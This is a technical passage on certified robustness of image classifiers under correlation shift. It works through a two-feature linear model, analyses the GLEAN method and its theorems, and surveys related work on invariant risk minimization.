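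The size of the radius may help catch some attacks, but it cannot catch mistakes that come from relying on the wrong feature. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so an operator could treat inputs with small radii as suspicious. Cullen and colleagues accept that this may work for comparing inputs, but call it a heuristic with no theory behind it. In Colored MNIST, it can miss a digit whose color conflicts with its shape. Such a digit is an ordinary image, far from the boundary of a classifier that follows color, so its radius is not small enough to look suspicious.

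They also point out that a radius is hard to interpret unless we know how far apart the relevant images are. A radius of 2 might reach every other image in one data set and none in another. For Colored MNIST, the relevant distance is between a red digit and the same digit in green. The maximum radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.953, which covers at most about a seventh of that distance.

Certificates might help an attacker, who can use them to learn where adversarial examples cannot be and search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. A correlation shift involves no attacker, so hiding the radii would not improve accuracy.

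*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification (ℓp is the family of distance measures that includes ℓ2). It argues that a model must at least resist small perturbations to be used where security is critical, and that proofs are valuable because they end the cycle of new attacks and new defenses. Cullen and colleagues consider a similar objection, that any certified improvement makes a model somewhat safer. They agree, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the gain.

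The Colored MNIST results are evidence against treating a large radius as a reason to trust an answer. The Consistency model meets the minimal requirement almost perfectly within the radii that CERTIFY can measure, yet it fails to give the right answer on about 89% of the test images. This doesn't refute the case for the requirement, which was never meant to ensure accuracy.

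## A two-feature model that can be worked by hand

The published tables for Colored MNIST contain only totals, so they don't show how much of the lost certified accuracy came from wrong answers and how much from smaller radii. A model that takes two numbers as input instead of an image reproduces the failure and lets us separate these two effects with a few lines of algebra. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published experiment, although several papers analyze similar models.

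### The set-up

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features:

z1 = y + noise

z2 = 3a + noise

The core feature is z1. The spurious feature, z2, depends on a, which, like y, is either +1 or −1. a equals y with probability ρ, so ρ is the share of aligned examples. Each feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 0.3. As in the cows and camels example, ρ is 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test time.

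The factor of 3 makes the spurious feature the larger one. Reversing the sign of y moves the input by 2, and reversing the sign of a moves it by 6. For comparison, a red digit and its green copy are about 6.6 apart in the smaller version of Colored MNIST.

The classifier is linear. It computes w·z = w1z1 + w2z2 and answers with the sign of the result. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing doesn't change the answers of such a classifier, because more than half of the noisy copies always lie on the same side of a straight boundary as z itself. As with the color detector, the certified radius is the distance to the boundary:

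R = |w·z|/‖w‖.

The noise level σ doesn't appear in this formula, so the noise used for certification has no effect in this model, apart from the limits of sampling. Noise still matters in training. Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy inputs, with the same σ they later use for smoothing, because a network that has seen only clean images may not recognize the noisy copies. Any effect of σ below comes from this training step.

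### Certified accuracy by group

The margin is y(w·z)/‖w‖, where y is the label. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and its absolute value is the certified radius. An example counts toward certified accuracy at radius r exactly when its margin is at least r.

Within each group, the margin is Gaussian with standard deviation s. Its mean is (w1 + 3w2)/‖w‖ for aligned examples and (w1 − 3w2)/‖w‖ for conflicting ones, because there the spurious feature pulls toward the wrong answer. Certified accuracy at radius r is therefore

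C(r) = ρ · Φ((m₊ − r)/s) + (1 − ρ) · Φ((m₋ − r)/s),

where m₊ and m₋ are the aligned and conflicting means.

This is a straight line in ρ. If the aligned group has the higher value, each percentage point of inputs that moves from the aligned group to the conflicting group lowers certified accuracy by the same amount. Certified accuracy is lowest at ρ = 0, where it equals the conflicting group's value. More generally, the lowest certified accuracy over all mixtures of groups is that of the worst group. This holds for any classifier and any number of groups, as long as the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. If a hospital also replaces its scanner, the groups' values change and the line no longer applies.

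Two measurements are enough to find each group's certified accuracy, even without group labels. If C₉₀ is the overall certified accuracy at ρ = 0.9 and C₁₀ is the same quantity at ρ = 0.1, the aligned group's certified accuracy is (9C₉₀ − C₁₀)/8 and the conflicting group's is (9C₁₀ − C₉₀)/8. Certifying one Colored MNIST model before and after the shift would therefore have yielded the missing group results.

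### Noise hides the smaller feature first

Now fit w by least squares, which minimizes the average squared difference between y and w·z. Training noise with standard deviation σ raises the noise variance in each feature from s² to v = s² + σ². Let κ = 2ρ − 1, which is the average of a·y and equals 0.8 in training. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives two equations:

(1 + v)w1 + 3κw2 = 1

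3κw1 + (9 + v)w2 = 3κ

Multiply the first by 3κ and subtract the second. The right-hand sides cancel, which leaves the ratio of the weights:

w2/w1 = 3κv / (9(1 − κ²) + v).

The ratio is zero when v is zero, because a noise-free core feature determines the label by itself. It rises with v toward 3κ, or 2.4, so more training noise always shifts weight toward the spurious feature.

This happens because enough noise makes the core feature a worse predictor of the training labels than the spurious feature. Without added noise, the core feature alone predicts 99.96% of the labels correctly, and the spurious feature alone predicts 90%. The core feature's accuracy falls to 95.7% at σ = 0.5 and 83.1% at σ = 1, where the spurious feature's accuracy is still 89.8%. The core feature loses more accuracy because its signal is smaller (size 1, compared with 3 for the spurious feature).

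The model misclassifies a typical conflicting example once 3w2 exceeds w1, which means w2/w1 exceeds one third. With these numbers, this happens at a σ of about 0.66.

How much the extra weight lowers test accuracy depends on the spurious feature's size. If that size were 1 instead of 3, training at σ = 1 would give almost the same ratio, 0.60, but the core feature would still outweigh the spurious one on a typical conflicting example. Test accuracy would be about 89%, compared with 11% at size 3.

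### The same classifiers before and after the shift

The table compares classifiers trained with three amounts of noise to one that uses only the core feature. "Before" means fresh examples with ρ = 0.9, and "after" means examples with ρ = 0.1. All radii are exact distances, so CERTIFY's sampling ceiling doesn't apply.

| Training noise σ | w2/w1 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Certified at 0.5 before | Certified at 0.5 after | Certified at 1.5 before | Certified at 1.5 after |
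|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.5% | 85.9% | 13.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 98.5% | 86.3% | 92.6% | 33.5% | 61.3% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 90.1% | 10.9% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 89.9% | 10.0% |
| Core feature only | 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

At σ = 1, the classifier behaves like the color detector on Colored MNIST, and its accuracy roughly equals the share of aligned examples.

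This classifier would look best at large radii in the usual evaluation, which uses data from the training distribution. As the training noise increases, certified accuracy at 1.5 rises from 13.8% to 61.3% to 89.9%, and ACR rises from 1.15 to 1.51 to 2.17. After the shift, ACR instead falls as the training noise increases, from 0.84 to 0.46 to 0.24. A developer who chose σ by either measure before the shift would pick the classifier that later fails on about nine examples in ten.

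At radius 0.5, the evaluation before the shift gives the opposite result, with certified accuracy falling from 97.5% to 90.0%. The core feature can support a radius of 0.5 but not 1.5, because its class means are only 1 away from the best boundary. A classifier that relies on it alone can't certify a typical example beyond that distance, so larger radii have to come from the spurious feature.

### Eroded margin and certified error

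Conflicting examples can reduce certified accuracy in two ways that have different consequences. With an eroded margin, the answer is still right, but the spurious feature has pulled the example toward the boundary and its radius is now below r. With a certified error, the answer is wrong and its certified radius is at least r. (Zhai and colleagues use "certified error" more broadly, for every example that doesn't count toward certified accuracy.)

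The next table divides the conflicting examples by outcome at r = 0.5.

| Training noise σ | Right, radius at least 0.5 | Right, radius below 0.5 (eroded margin) | Wrong, radius below 0.5 | Wrong, radius at least 0.5 (certified error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 15.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 26.1% | 58.7% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 24.7% | 74.3% |

At σ = 0.5, the shift lowers certified accuracy by 59 percentage points, and about four fifths of that loss comes from reduced margins. Accuracy is still 86%, so a test of accuracy alone would miss most of the loss. At σ = 1, certified accuracy falls by 80 points, and nearly all of that loss comes from wrong answers, most of which are certified. The two mechanisms are stages of one process, since an example's margin has to shrink to zero before it can grow on the wrong side of the boundary.

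An operator without the true labels sees only what share of inputs has a radius of at least 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the shift reduces this share from 93% to 34%, which is a clear warning. At σ = 1, the warning is weaker even though the failure is worse. The share falls only from 97% to 77%, while accuracy drops from 90% to 11%.

### Noise as a penalty on large weights

For least squares, adding noise to the training inputs has the same average effect as penalizing large weights. The squared error, averaged over the added noise, equals the squared error without it plus a ridge penalty, σ²‖w‖². *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) summarizes the general version of this equivalence for models that already fit their training points. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) derives a weighted ridge penalty for random feature models, which are networks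 with a random, fixed first layer.

Results on ridge penalties therefore apply to noise as well. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study how such a penalty affects reliance on a spurious feature. They measure this reliance as the covariance between the model's output and the original label after the object in the image is replaced with an unrelated one. For example, if a truck replaces a boat on blue water, any remaining covariance must come from the background.

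They prove that linear regression without a penalty has an expected covariance of zero, and that the covariance at first grows as the penalty increases. If the training set is large enough relative to the number of features, the penalty with the lowest test loss on the training distribution lies in the range where the covariance is still growing. Tuning the penalty for ordinary test performance therefore leads to some reliance on the background, as in the two-feature model at large radii.

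Their regression gives the spurious feature zero weight at σ = 0 because the label depends on a core feature that is observed exactly, and the only noise is in the label. In the two-feature model, the core feature is slightly noisy even at σ = 0, so the spurious feature adds information and gets a small weight.

Bombari and Mondelli also find that very large penalties bring the covariance back to zero. The covariance falls because all outputs shrink, and shrinking an output doesn't change its sign, so the fall does little to help classification. In the two-feature model, the same covariance peaks at a σ of about 1.3 and then falls, while w2/w1 keeps rising toward 2.4.

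Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, support the role of scale. They rescaled the backgrounds in pictures of boats and trucks so that the variation was less concentrated in a few directions. The more they did this, the less the regression relied on the background.

Neural networks may do worse than the row for σ = 0 suggests. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on a version of Colored MNIST with only zeros and ones, and the network relied on color even with almost no penalty. They explain this with a random feature model, which they prove behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty from the nonlinear activation function.

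### When noise reduces the reliance

Noise can also have the opposite effect. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern, such as a small square in a corner, to a few training images of one class. With some patterns, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough for a network to associate the pattern with the class. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs weakened the association, as did penalizing large weights, but neither removed it completely. With suitable settings, both methods improved accuracy on test images that contained the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

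The two results are compatible, because noise suppresses the features that vary least over the training set. Suppose a pattern of size 3 appears in one training example in a thousand. Its variance is about 0.009, so training noise with a variance of 1 is much larger. In the two-feature model, the spurious feature has a variance of about 9 and the core feature about 1, so noise suppresses the core feature more. Whether noise helps therefore depends on how widespread and how large the spurious feature is, and colors and backgrounds are usually both widespread and large.

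Balancing the groups removes the effect in the two-feature model. If aligned and conflicting examples have equal total weight in training, κ is zero, and so is w2/w1 at every noise level.

This remedy can fail when a large network is trained on finite data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers on data from a similar Gaussian model with 100 core and 100 spurious coordinates. They used 3,000 training examples, 90% of them aligned, and gave all four groups equal total weight. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a classifier too small to fit every training example. Worst-group error leveled off at about 55% for much larger classifiers, which used the spurious feature for most examples and memorized the few that contradicted it.

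Sagawa and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on weights improved the worst group's results for large models in image experiments, presumably because it makes memorization harder. In the two-feature model with unequal groups, the same penalty hurts the worst group. The formula for w2/w1 is derived for unlimited data, where memorization is impossible, so it can't be used to predict which effect is larger in a large network.

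### Related models of worst-group error

Theoretical work often uses this basic construction, with a Gaussian cloud for each group. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) uses a version in which each feature is a vector and its strength is the squared length of its mean. By that measure, the core feature in this section's model has strength 1 and the spurious feature has strength 9.

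The most similar model is in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026), which also uses one core and one spurious number. Its error formulas for the two groups match the formula for C(r) at r = 0. The paper proves that the linear classifier with the lowest worst-group error ignores the spurious feature. That classifier's error is 15.9% when the core feature has size 1, the spurious feature has size 2 and the noise has standard deviation 1. Separate classifiers for aligned and conflicting examples would reduce the error to 1.3%, but using them requires knowing which kind each example is.

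Their proof extends directly to certified accuracy. It shows that no choice of weights can raise both groups' mean margins above the size of the core feature, and requiring a radius of r subtracts the same amount from both margins. The core-only classifier therefore has the highest worst-group certified accuracy of any linear classifier at every radius. In the two-feature model, that maximum is 95.2% at radius 0.5 but only 4.8% at radius 1.5, so no linear classifier can have both large radii and protection against the shift.

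Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, split the worst group's error into a spurious part that raises it and a core part that lowers it. These parts correspond to 3w2 and w1 in the conflicting margin. Their derivation assumes that training contains practically no conflicting examples. With none at all (κ = 1), the formula for w2/w1 gives 3 at every noise level, because the two features always agree in the training data. Training noise can change this ratio only if some conflicting examples are present.

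Least squares is convenient, but it would also be reasonable to choose the weights that make the fewest classification errors. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives an equation for the linear classifier that does this on a Gaussian mixture of this kind. Applied to the noisy training inputs here, the equation gives weight ratios of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.41 for the three noise levels, compared with 0.06, 0.23 and 0.60 for least squares.

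The effect is in the same direction but smaller. At σ = 0.5, test accuracy would be 98% instead of 86%. At σ = 1, it would be 32% instead of 11%, and certified errors would make up 16% of the conflicting examples instead of 74%. Least squares exaggerates the effect partly because it also penalizes outputs that are too far on the correct side, which matters little for classification.

### Where the model stops

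Real networks aren't linear, so smoothing can change their predictions. Images also contain many features of different sizes, and a network can combine them in ways that depend on the input. The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to images, but the decomposition by group does.

The two-feature model also has no label noise. Flipping labels as in Colored MNIST, with the spurious feature tied to the flipped label, raises w2/w1 to about 1.2 even without training noise (σ = 0), and the classifier then scores 10% after the shift. The failure on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence for the effect of training noise.

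A better test is whether accuracy after the shift falls as σ rises. In the experiments by Qiao and colleagues, raising σ from 0.12 to 0.25 reduced this accuracy for all four baselines on Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature is a large block of color. It did not reduce it for any of them on CelebA, where the spurious feature is hair color. The prediction therefore has some support on Colored MNIST but none on CelebA.

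## GLEAN: certifying a classifier trained to ignore the spurious feature

In the two-feature model, the linear classifier with the highest worst-group certified accuracy gives the spurious feature no weight. Qiao and colleagues try to train such a classifier on images and certify its predictions. Their method, GLEAN, combines an invariance penalty, which discourages reliance on features like color, with an encoder whose output cannot change faster than its input. On the reversed test set of Colored MNIST, GLEAN is about 65% accurate, compared with at most 27% for the four baselines. Its certificate is sound for each image, but the theorem meant to extend it to new domains proves very little.

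### The causal graph and the penalty

Qiao and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables are the image X, the label Y, the core features C, the spurious features S and the domain D. An arrow runs from C to Y, while the link between S and Y can change with D. Their central assumption is that P(Y|C), the probability of each label given the core features, is the same in every domain. A classifier that recovered C from the image and used only C would then keep working after a correlation shift.

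The data contain no labels for C or S, so training has to find C by comparing domains. An encoder Ψ turns the image into a list of numbers z, and a classifier β turns z into a prediction. GLEAN trains both with IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced:

loss = Σ over training domains d of [R_d(β∘Ψ) + λ · (derivative of R_d(w·(β∘Ψ)) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

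Here β∘Ψ is the encoder followed by the classifier, R_d is its average prediction loss in domain d, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative measures how the loss in one domain would change after scaling all outputs by a number w slightly different from 1. If it is zero in every domain, making the outputs slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss in any of them.

A small calculation shows how this penalizes reliance on color. Let the labels be +1 and −1 and the loss be half the squared difference between output and label. A predictor that outputs c for red and −c for green has derivative c(c − m), where m is the average product of color and label. This average is 0.8 in the training domain where color agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 0.6 in the one where it agrees 80% of the time. The best compromise is c = 0.7, with derivatives of −0.07 and 0.07. A predictor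 that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to shape has a derivative of zero in both domains, because shape agrees with the label equally often in each.

The color predictor still has the lower prediction loss, 0.51 against 0.75 summed over the two domains. Its squared derivatives add up to only about 0.01, so λ must exceed about 25 before the shape predictor has the lower total. On Colored MNIST, Qiao and colleagues keep λ at 1 for the first 100 of 500 passes through the data, so that the network first learns general features, and then raise it to 10,000.

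### An encoder that cannot stretch distances

An ordinary network can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in z, so a radius around z would not guarantee anything about changes to the image. GLEAN therefore builds the encoder from 1-Lipschitz layers. Such a layer never moves two inputs farther apart, and neither does a chain of them.

For the linear layers, Qiao and colleagues use the Cayley transform. They subtract the transpose of the weight matrix W from W itself, which gives a matrix A, and compute

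Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The result Q is always orthogonal, which means that it rotates vectors without changing their length. For example, if A has zeros on the diagonal and 1 and −1 off it, Q is a rotation by 90 degrees. Training can change W freely, and the layer stays 1-Lipschitz. Convolutional layers use the same formula after a Fourier transform, which makes the matrix inverse cheaper to compute.

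GroupSort replaces the usual activation function between the linear layers. It divides the values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting never moves two lists farther apart, but it can bring them closer together. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) both become (1, 3).

An encoder of this kind can discard color completely. A pixel with brightness x has red and green values (x, 0) in a red digit and (0, x) in its green copy. If GroupSort pairs the two values, both pixels become (0, x). The two images are about 6.6 apart at the input (in the 14 × 14 version), but sorting makes them identical and preserves the digit's shape. GLEAN does not prescribe this pairing, so the encoder would have to learn it, or something equivalent, during training.

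### From the encoding back to the image

To certify an image, GLEAN proceeds as follows.

1. Run the encoder once to get z.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to z many times, and count the answers of β, with the usual settings of CERTIFY.
3. Compute the certified radius R_z around z from these counts.
4. Divide R_z by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L to get a radius around the image. Here L is 1, so the number stays the same.

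Training also adds Gaussian noise to z, so that β gets used to it.

In GLEAN, β is only the last linear layer of the network, so the smoothing step is unnecessary when there are two classes. As in the two-feature model, the radius is the distance from z to a flat boundary, which one could compute directly, with no sampling and no chance of error. GLEAN's certificate amounts to the Lipschitz certificate |f(x)|/K described at the start, capped at CERTIFY's maximum of 3.81σ.

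The published scores fit this reading. On CelebA, certified accuracy at radii 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 is 57%, 52%, 49% and 42% at σ = 0.12, and 54%, 52%, 49% and 43% at σ = 0.25. On Colored MNIST, certified accuracy at a given radius differs by two to four percentage points between the two noise levels. ACR on that dataset rises from 0.2466 at σ = 0.12 to 0.4100 at σ = 0.25, but about nine tenths of the increase comes from radii above 0.457, which CERTIFY cannot return at σ = 0.12.

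### More correct answers, but no longer radii

The table gives GLEAN's results on the three reversed test sets. The last two columns show the mean radius of the correct answers, calculated as before by dividing ACR by accuracy.

| Data set | σ | Accuracy | Certified at 0.20 | Certified at 0.40 | ACR | Mean radius if correct, GLEAN | Mean radius if correct, Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
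| Colored MNIST | 0.12 | 64.3% | 55.8% | 44.9% | 0.2466 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.25 | 66.1% | 58.3% | 48.8% | 0.4100 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 0.12 | 62% | 52% | 42% | 0.2326 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.25 | 56% | 52% | 43% | 0.3772 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| DomainNet | 0.12 | 63% | 48% | 30% | 0.2088 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| DomainNet | 0.25 | 53% | 43% | 31% | 0.2749 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

GLEAN has the highest accuracy and ACR in all six settings. Its correct predictions have smaller certified radii on average than Consistency's in every setting, so its ACR is higher than Consistency's only because it is more accurate. On Colored MNIST at σ = 0.25, GLEAN's accuracy is about 6.2 times Consistency's, but its ACR is only 4.1 times as high.

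Accuracy also explains most of GLEAN's advantage over the other baselines. Across all baselines and settings, GLEAN has the shorter mean radius in 15 of 24 comparisons. The clearest exception is SmoothAdv on Colored MNIST at σ = 0.12, where GLEAN has 2.4 times the accuracy and twice the mean radius, so both contribute to its advantage.

GLEAN's shorter radii lower its certified accuracy on DomainNet. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.50, its certified accuracy is 22%, compared with 25% for Consistency and 26% for MACER. At radius 0.90, it is 13%, compared with 24% for both. Qiao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and argue that accuracy at small radii matters more.

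The baselines all score below chance, so they are easy to beat. GLEAN's results are mixed when compared with better reference points. On Colored MNIST, the original network with the invariance penalty and no certificate reached 66.9%, so certification lowers GLEAN's accuracy by at most about three points, which is a good result. But a classifier that gives every image the same label has a higher ACR than GLEAN in four of the six settings. On DomainNet at σ = 0.25, GLEAN's accuracy is 53%, which is indistinguishable from guessing if it was measured on about 100 test images.

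### Ablations

Qiao and colleagues removed one component at a time. Without the invariance penalty, the results got worse on all three data sets. Without the Lipschitz constraint, the results got slightly worse on Colored MNIST and CelebA but better on DomainNet. Qiao and colleagues attribute the DomainNet improvement to the constraint limiting what the network can learn.

It's hard to conclude much from the second comparison. Without the constraint, the radii are distances between encodings, and we can't infer anything definite about images from them. An encoder that multiplied z by ten would lengthen every radius tenfold, up to the ceiling, without making the model more robust.

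The most useful comparison would be an ordinary smoothed classifier trained with the same penalty. None of the four baselines uses the penalty or domain labels, so the experiments don't show what GLEAN's encoder adds. The accuracy of the original network with the penalty suggests that the penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain in correctness, at least on Colored MNIST.

### Choosing λ without seeing the test domain

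Qiao and colleagues tried values of λ from 10 to 1,000,000. Certified accuracy rose until λ reached 10,000 on Colored MNIST and about 1,000 on CelebA, then leveled off. They used 10,000 everywhere and do not describe a validation set. The exact value matters little on the plateau, but a developer who has data only from the training domains would not see this. On those domains, color predicts the label better than shape does, so ordinary validation favors a small λ.

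Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much depends on this choice. They trained 45,900 networks, using nine training methods on seven data sets, and compared three rules for selecting settings such as λ. On Colored MNIST, they used each of the three domains once as the test domain and averaged the scores.

| Basis for selecting the settings | Standard training | Invariance penalty |
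|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Averaging over the three choices of test domain explains the scores near 52%. If the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, its color correlation roughly cancels the other one, and a classifier does best by following shape, which gives up to 75%. If the reversed domain is the test domain, a classifier that follows color gets 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53.3%. With the first rule, then, the penalty apparently gave no protection when the reversed domain was the test domain, which is the one case it was designed for. It has a large advantage only when the settings are chosen using the test domain.

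Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject that last rule as a valid benchmark. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The original experiment has the same weakness. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that Arjovsky and colleagues picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test domains.

There are two replies. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the problem to the selection rule, because validation images from the training domains carry the same spurious correlation and so favor models that rely on it. The paper proposes its own selection procedure. The other reply is to collect a few labels from the new domain. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) proves for linear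 regression that a small labeled sample can identify the best of several candidate predictors if their errors in the new domain differ enough for that sample size.

On Colored MNIST, a classifier that relies on shape gets an average of 15 out of 20 labeled test images right, and one that relies on color gets 2. Twenty labeled test images would therefore be enough to choose λ in practice, but using them gives up GLEAN's aim of working in domains nobody has sampled.

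### Testing the theorems

GLEAN's guarantee for a single image holds because every image within R_z/L of x has an encoding within R_z of z, and the smoothed β predicts the same class throughout that region. The proof assumes only the Lipschitz bound on the encoder. As with ordinary smoothing, the guarantee therefore holds in any domain, even if the encoder has not discarded color.

The published theorem mistakenly defines the smoothed classifier by adding noise to the image before encoding, while the procedure adds noise to the encoding. The two resulting classifiers can disagree. Suppose the input is a single number x, the encoder returns |x|, and β predicts A when the encoding exceeds 0.5 and B otherwise. At x = 0 with σ = 1, noise added to the encoding pushes it above 0.5 in 31% of draws, so the prediction is B with a radius of 0.5. Noise added to the input gives an absolute value above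 0.5 in 62% of draws, so the prediction is A. Read literally, the theorem certifies B for a classifier that predicts A. Defining the smoothed classifier with noise on the encoding corrects the theorem, and the published radii remain valid because they were computed with noise on the encoding.

The cross-domain theorem has a more serious problem. It states that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for encodings of images from any two domains after any perturbation shorter than R_z. Qiao and colleagues explain that this applies if the two images have the same encoding. But then the conclusion is trivial, because a function always returns the same value for the same argument, whichever domains the images come from.

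If the encodings differ, the conclusion can be false. The classifier may give two images the same answer while one encoding lies 0.1 from the boundary and the other 0.9. A perturbation of length 0.5 can then change its answer for the first image but not the second.

The proof doesn't close this gap. It takes two images with the same prediction and infers from the invariance of P(Y|C) that β gives the same output for their encodings. But P(Y|C) describes how labels depend on the true core features, and implies nothing about β or about whether z contains exactly those features. The proof then assumes that the noise cannot change the distribution of β's outputs, which is close to assuming the result.

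A weaker version would be true and useful. If two encodings are a distance ε apart and the first has radius R_z, then the second has a radius of at least R_z − ε. On Colored MNIST, one could encode each red digit and its green copy, measure ε, and get a valid certificate that covers the change of color. Qiao and colleagues do not report these distances. The Lipschitz bound alone allows ε to be as large as 6.6 at 14 × 14 pixels, while the largest radius at σ = 0.12 is 0.457, so the certificate can cover the color change only if training has brought the two encodings much closer together than the bound guarantees.

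Because β is linear, the answer and the radius depend only on its final score, so the red digit and its green copy need only the same score, not the same encoding. An encoder could keep color in z as long as β gave it no weight. The training loss also depends only on the final score, so equal scores are a more natural goal than equal encodings. But a penalty of zero doesn't guarantee equal scores either.

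### A zero penalty that still leaves color in the score

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a counterexample that reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for color. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Color agrees 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other, and 10% at test time. The table shows the size of the score for three predictors trained with unlimited data and squared loss.

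| Predictor | Score when shape and color agree | Score when they conflict | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

All three predictors give every image the label that matches its shape, so they have the same accuracy. The second and third have zero penalty, and IRMv1 selects the second because its training loss is lower. The penalty has made the score depend more on color than it did after standard training.

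This matters for a certificate even though the accuracies are equal, because the radius in a network like GLEAN's is proportional to the score. Under IRMv1, conflicting images would have less than a third of the radius of the others, compared with almost half under standard training. This is the same loss of margin as in the two-feature model.

The penalty fails here because it checks only whether one common multiplier could improve the outputs, not whether some scores should rise and others fall. Adding training domains doesn't help if color disagrees with the label on less than 28% of the images in each. With real networks, IRMv1 and standard training had about the same test loss on a matching version of Colored MNIST, whereas IRMv1 was clearly better on the original version. The penalty is thus known to work on GLEAN's main benchmark.

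### Too few domains and too flexible a network

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze a Gaussian model with many core and spurious dimensions. When the encoder is linear, the best solution ignores the spurious features only if there are more training domains than spurious dimensions. With fewer domains, some predictor that uses spurious features meets the invariance condition exactly and has a lower training loss than the ideal predictor. GLEAN trains on two domains, which is enough for a single spurious dimension such as red versus green, but the difference between clip art and a sketch probably involves many.

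Their result for nonlinear encoders is worse. They construct an encoder that returns only the core features near the training domains and all features, including the spurious ones, elsewhere. Its penalty is almost zero, and it matches the ideal predictor on nearly all training data. Its accuracy is close to zero in a distant domain where the correlation is reversed.

This construction may not carry over to GLEAN, for two reasons. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that such an example needs domains that barely overlap, but the domains of Colored MNIST contain the same kinds of images. The constructed encoder also changes its behavior abruptly at the edge of the training data, which a 1-Lipschitz encoder can't do. The Lipschitz constraint may therefore protect against this failure, although a more gradual version could still occur.

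Large networks weaken the penalty in another way. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove that the penalty in each domain is at most a constant times the total training loss. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has a small penalty, even if it uses color. To fix this, they compute a modified penalty for imaginary domains, which they form by giving some training domains extra weight and others negative weight. In their experiments, this was more accurate than earlier versions of invariant risk minimization. GLEAN could adopt this method, since Qiao and colleagues note that other invariant learning methods could fill the same role.

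A strong penalty can also remove useful features. As Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, an encoder that returns zero for every image has a penalty of zero, so only the prediction loss discourages this solution. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports this outcome on a version of Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 ended with a training and test loss of 0.69, the loss from giving each label a probability of one half. The paper's alternative penalty reached a test loss of 0.64 to 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the ideal predictor. *DivIL* (2025) describes a milder form called "over-invariance", where the penalty discards some useful core features along with the spurious ones. GLEAN seems to avoid the extreme case on Colored MNIST, since its accuracy leveled off as λ grew and did not collapse.

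Kostin and colleagues say standard training often beats invariance methods on realistic data because the available domains usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features may predict the label only weakly. Slavutsky and Blei add a third reason, that P(Y|C) may vary between domains, as in their hospital example. They model the variation between domains and average over it, and report better results than invariance methods in such settings.

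One response is to keep the penalty and measure the remaining risk separately. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) does this for invariant risk minimization by estimating the worst error a trained classifier could have in a new domain, given assumptions about the causal graph.

### Other certificates that refer to domains

Some certified methods have similar-sounding aims but address other problems. In *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) use "domain" to mean a type of input, such as images or text. Their guarantees depend on the loss and on distances between a network's internal representations, so they apply to words as well as pixels, but they don't cover a change in the correlation between a feature and the label. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) has a chapter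 on certification against real-world distribution shifts and reports verified radii for several kinds of perturbation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each radius covers changes to a single image, not a correlation shift.

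## PACS, Camelyon17 and corrupted images: certified robustness under other shifts

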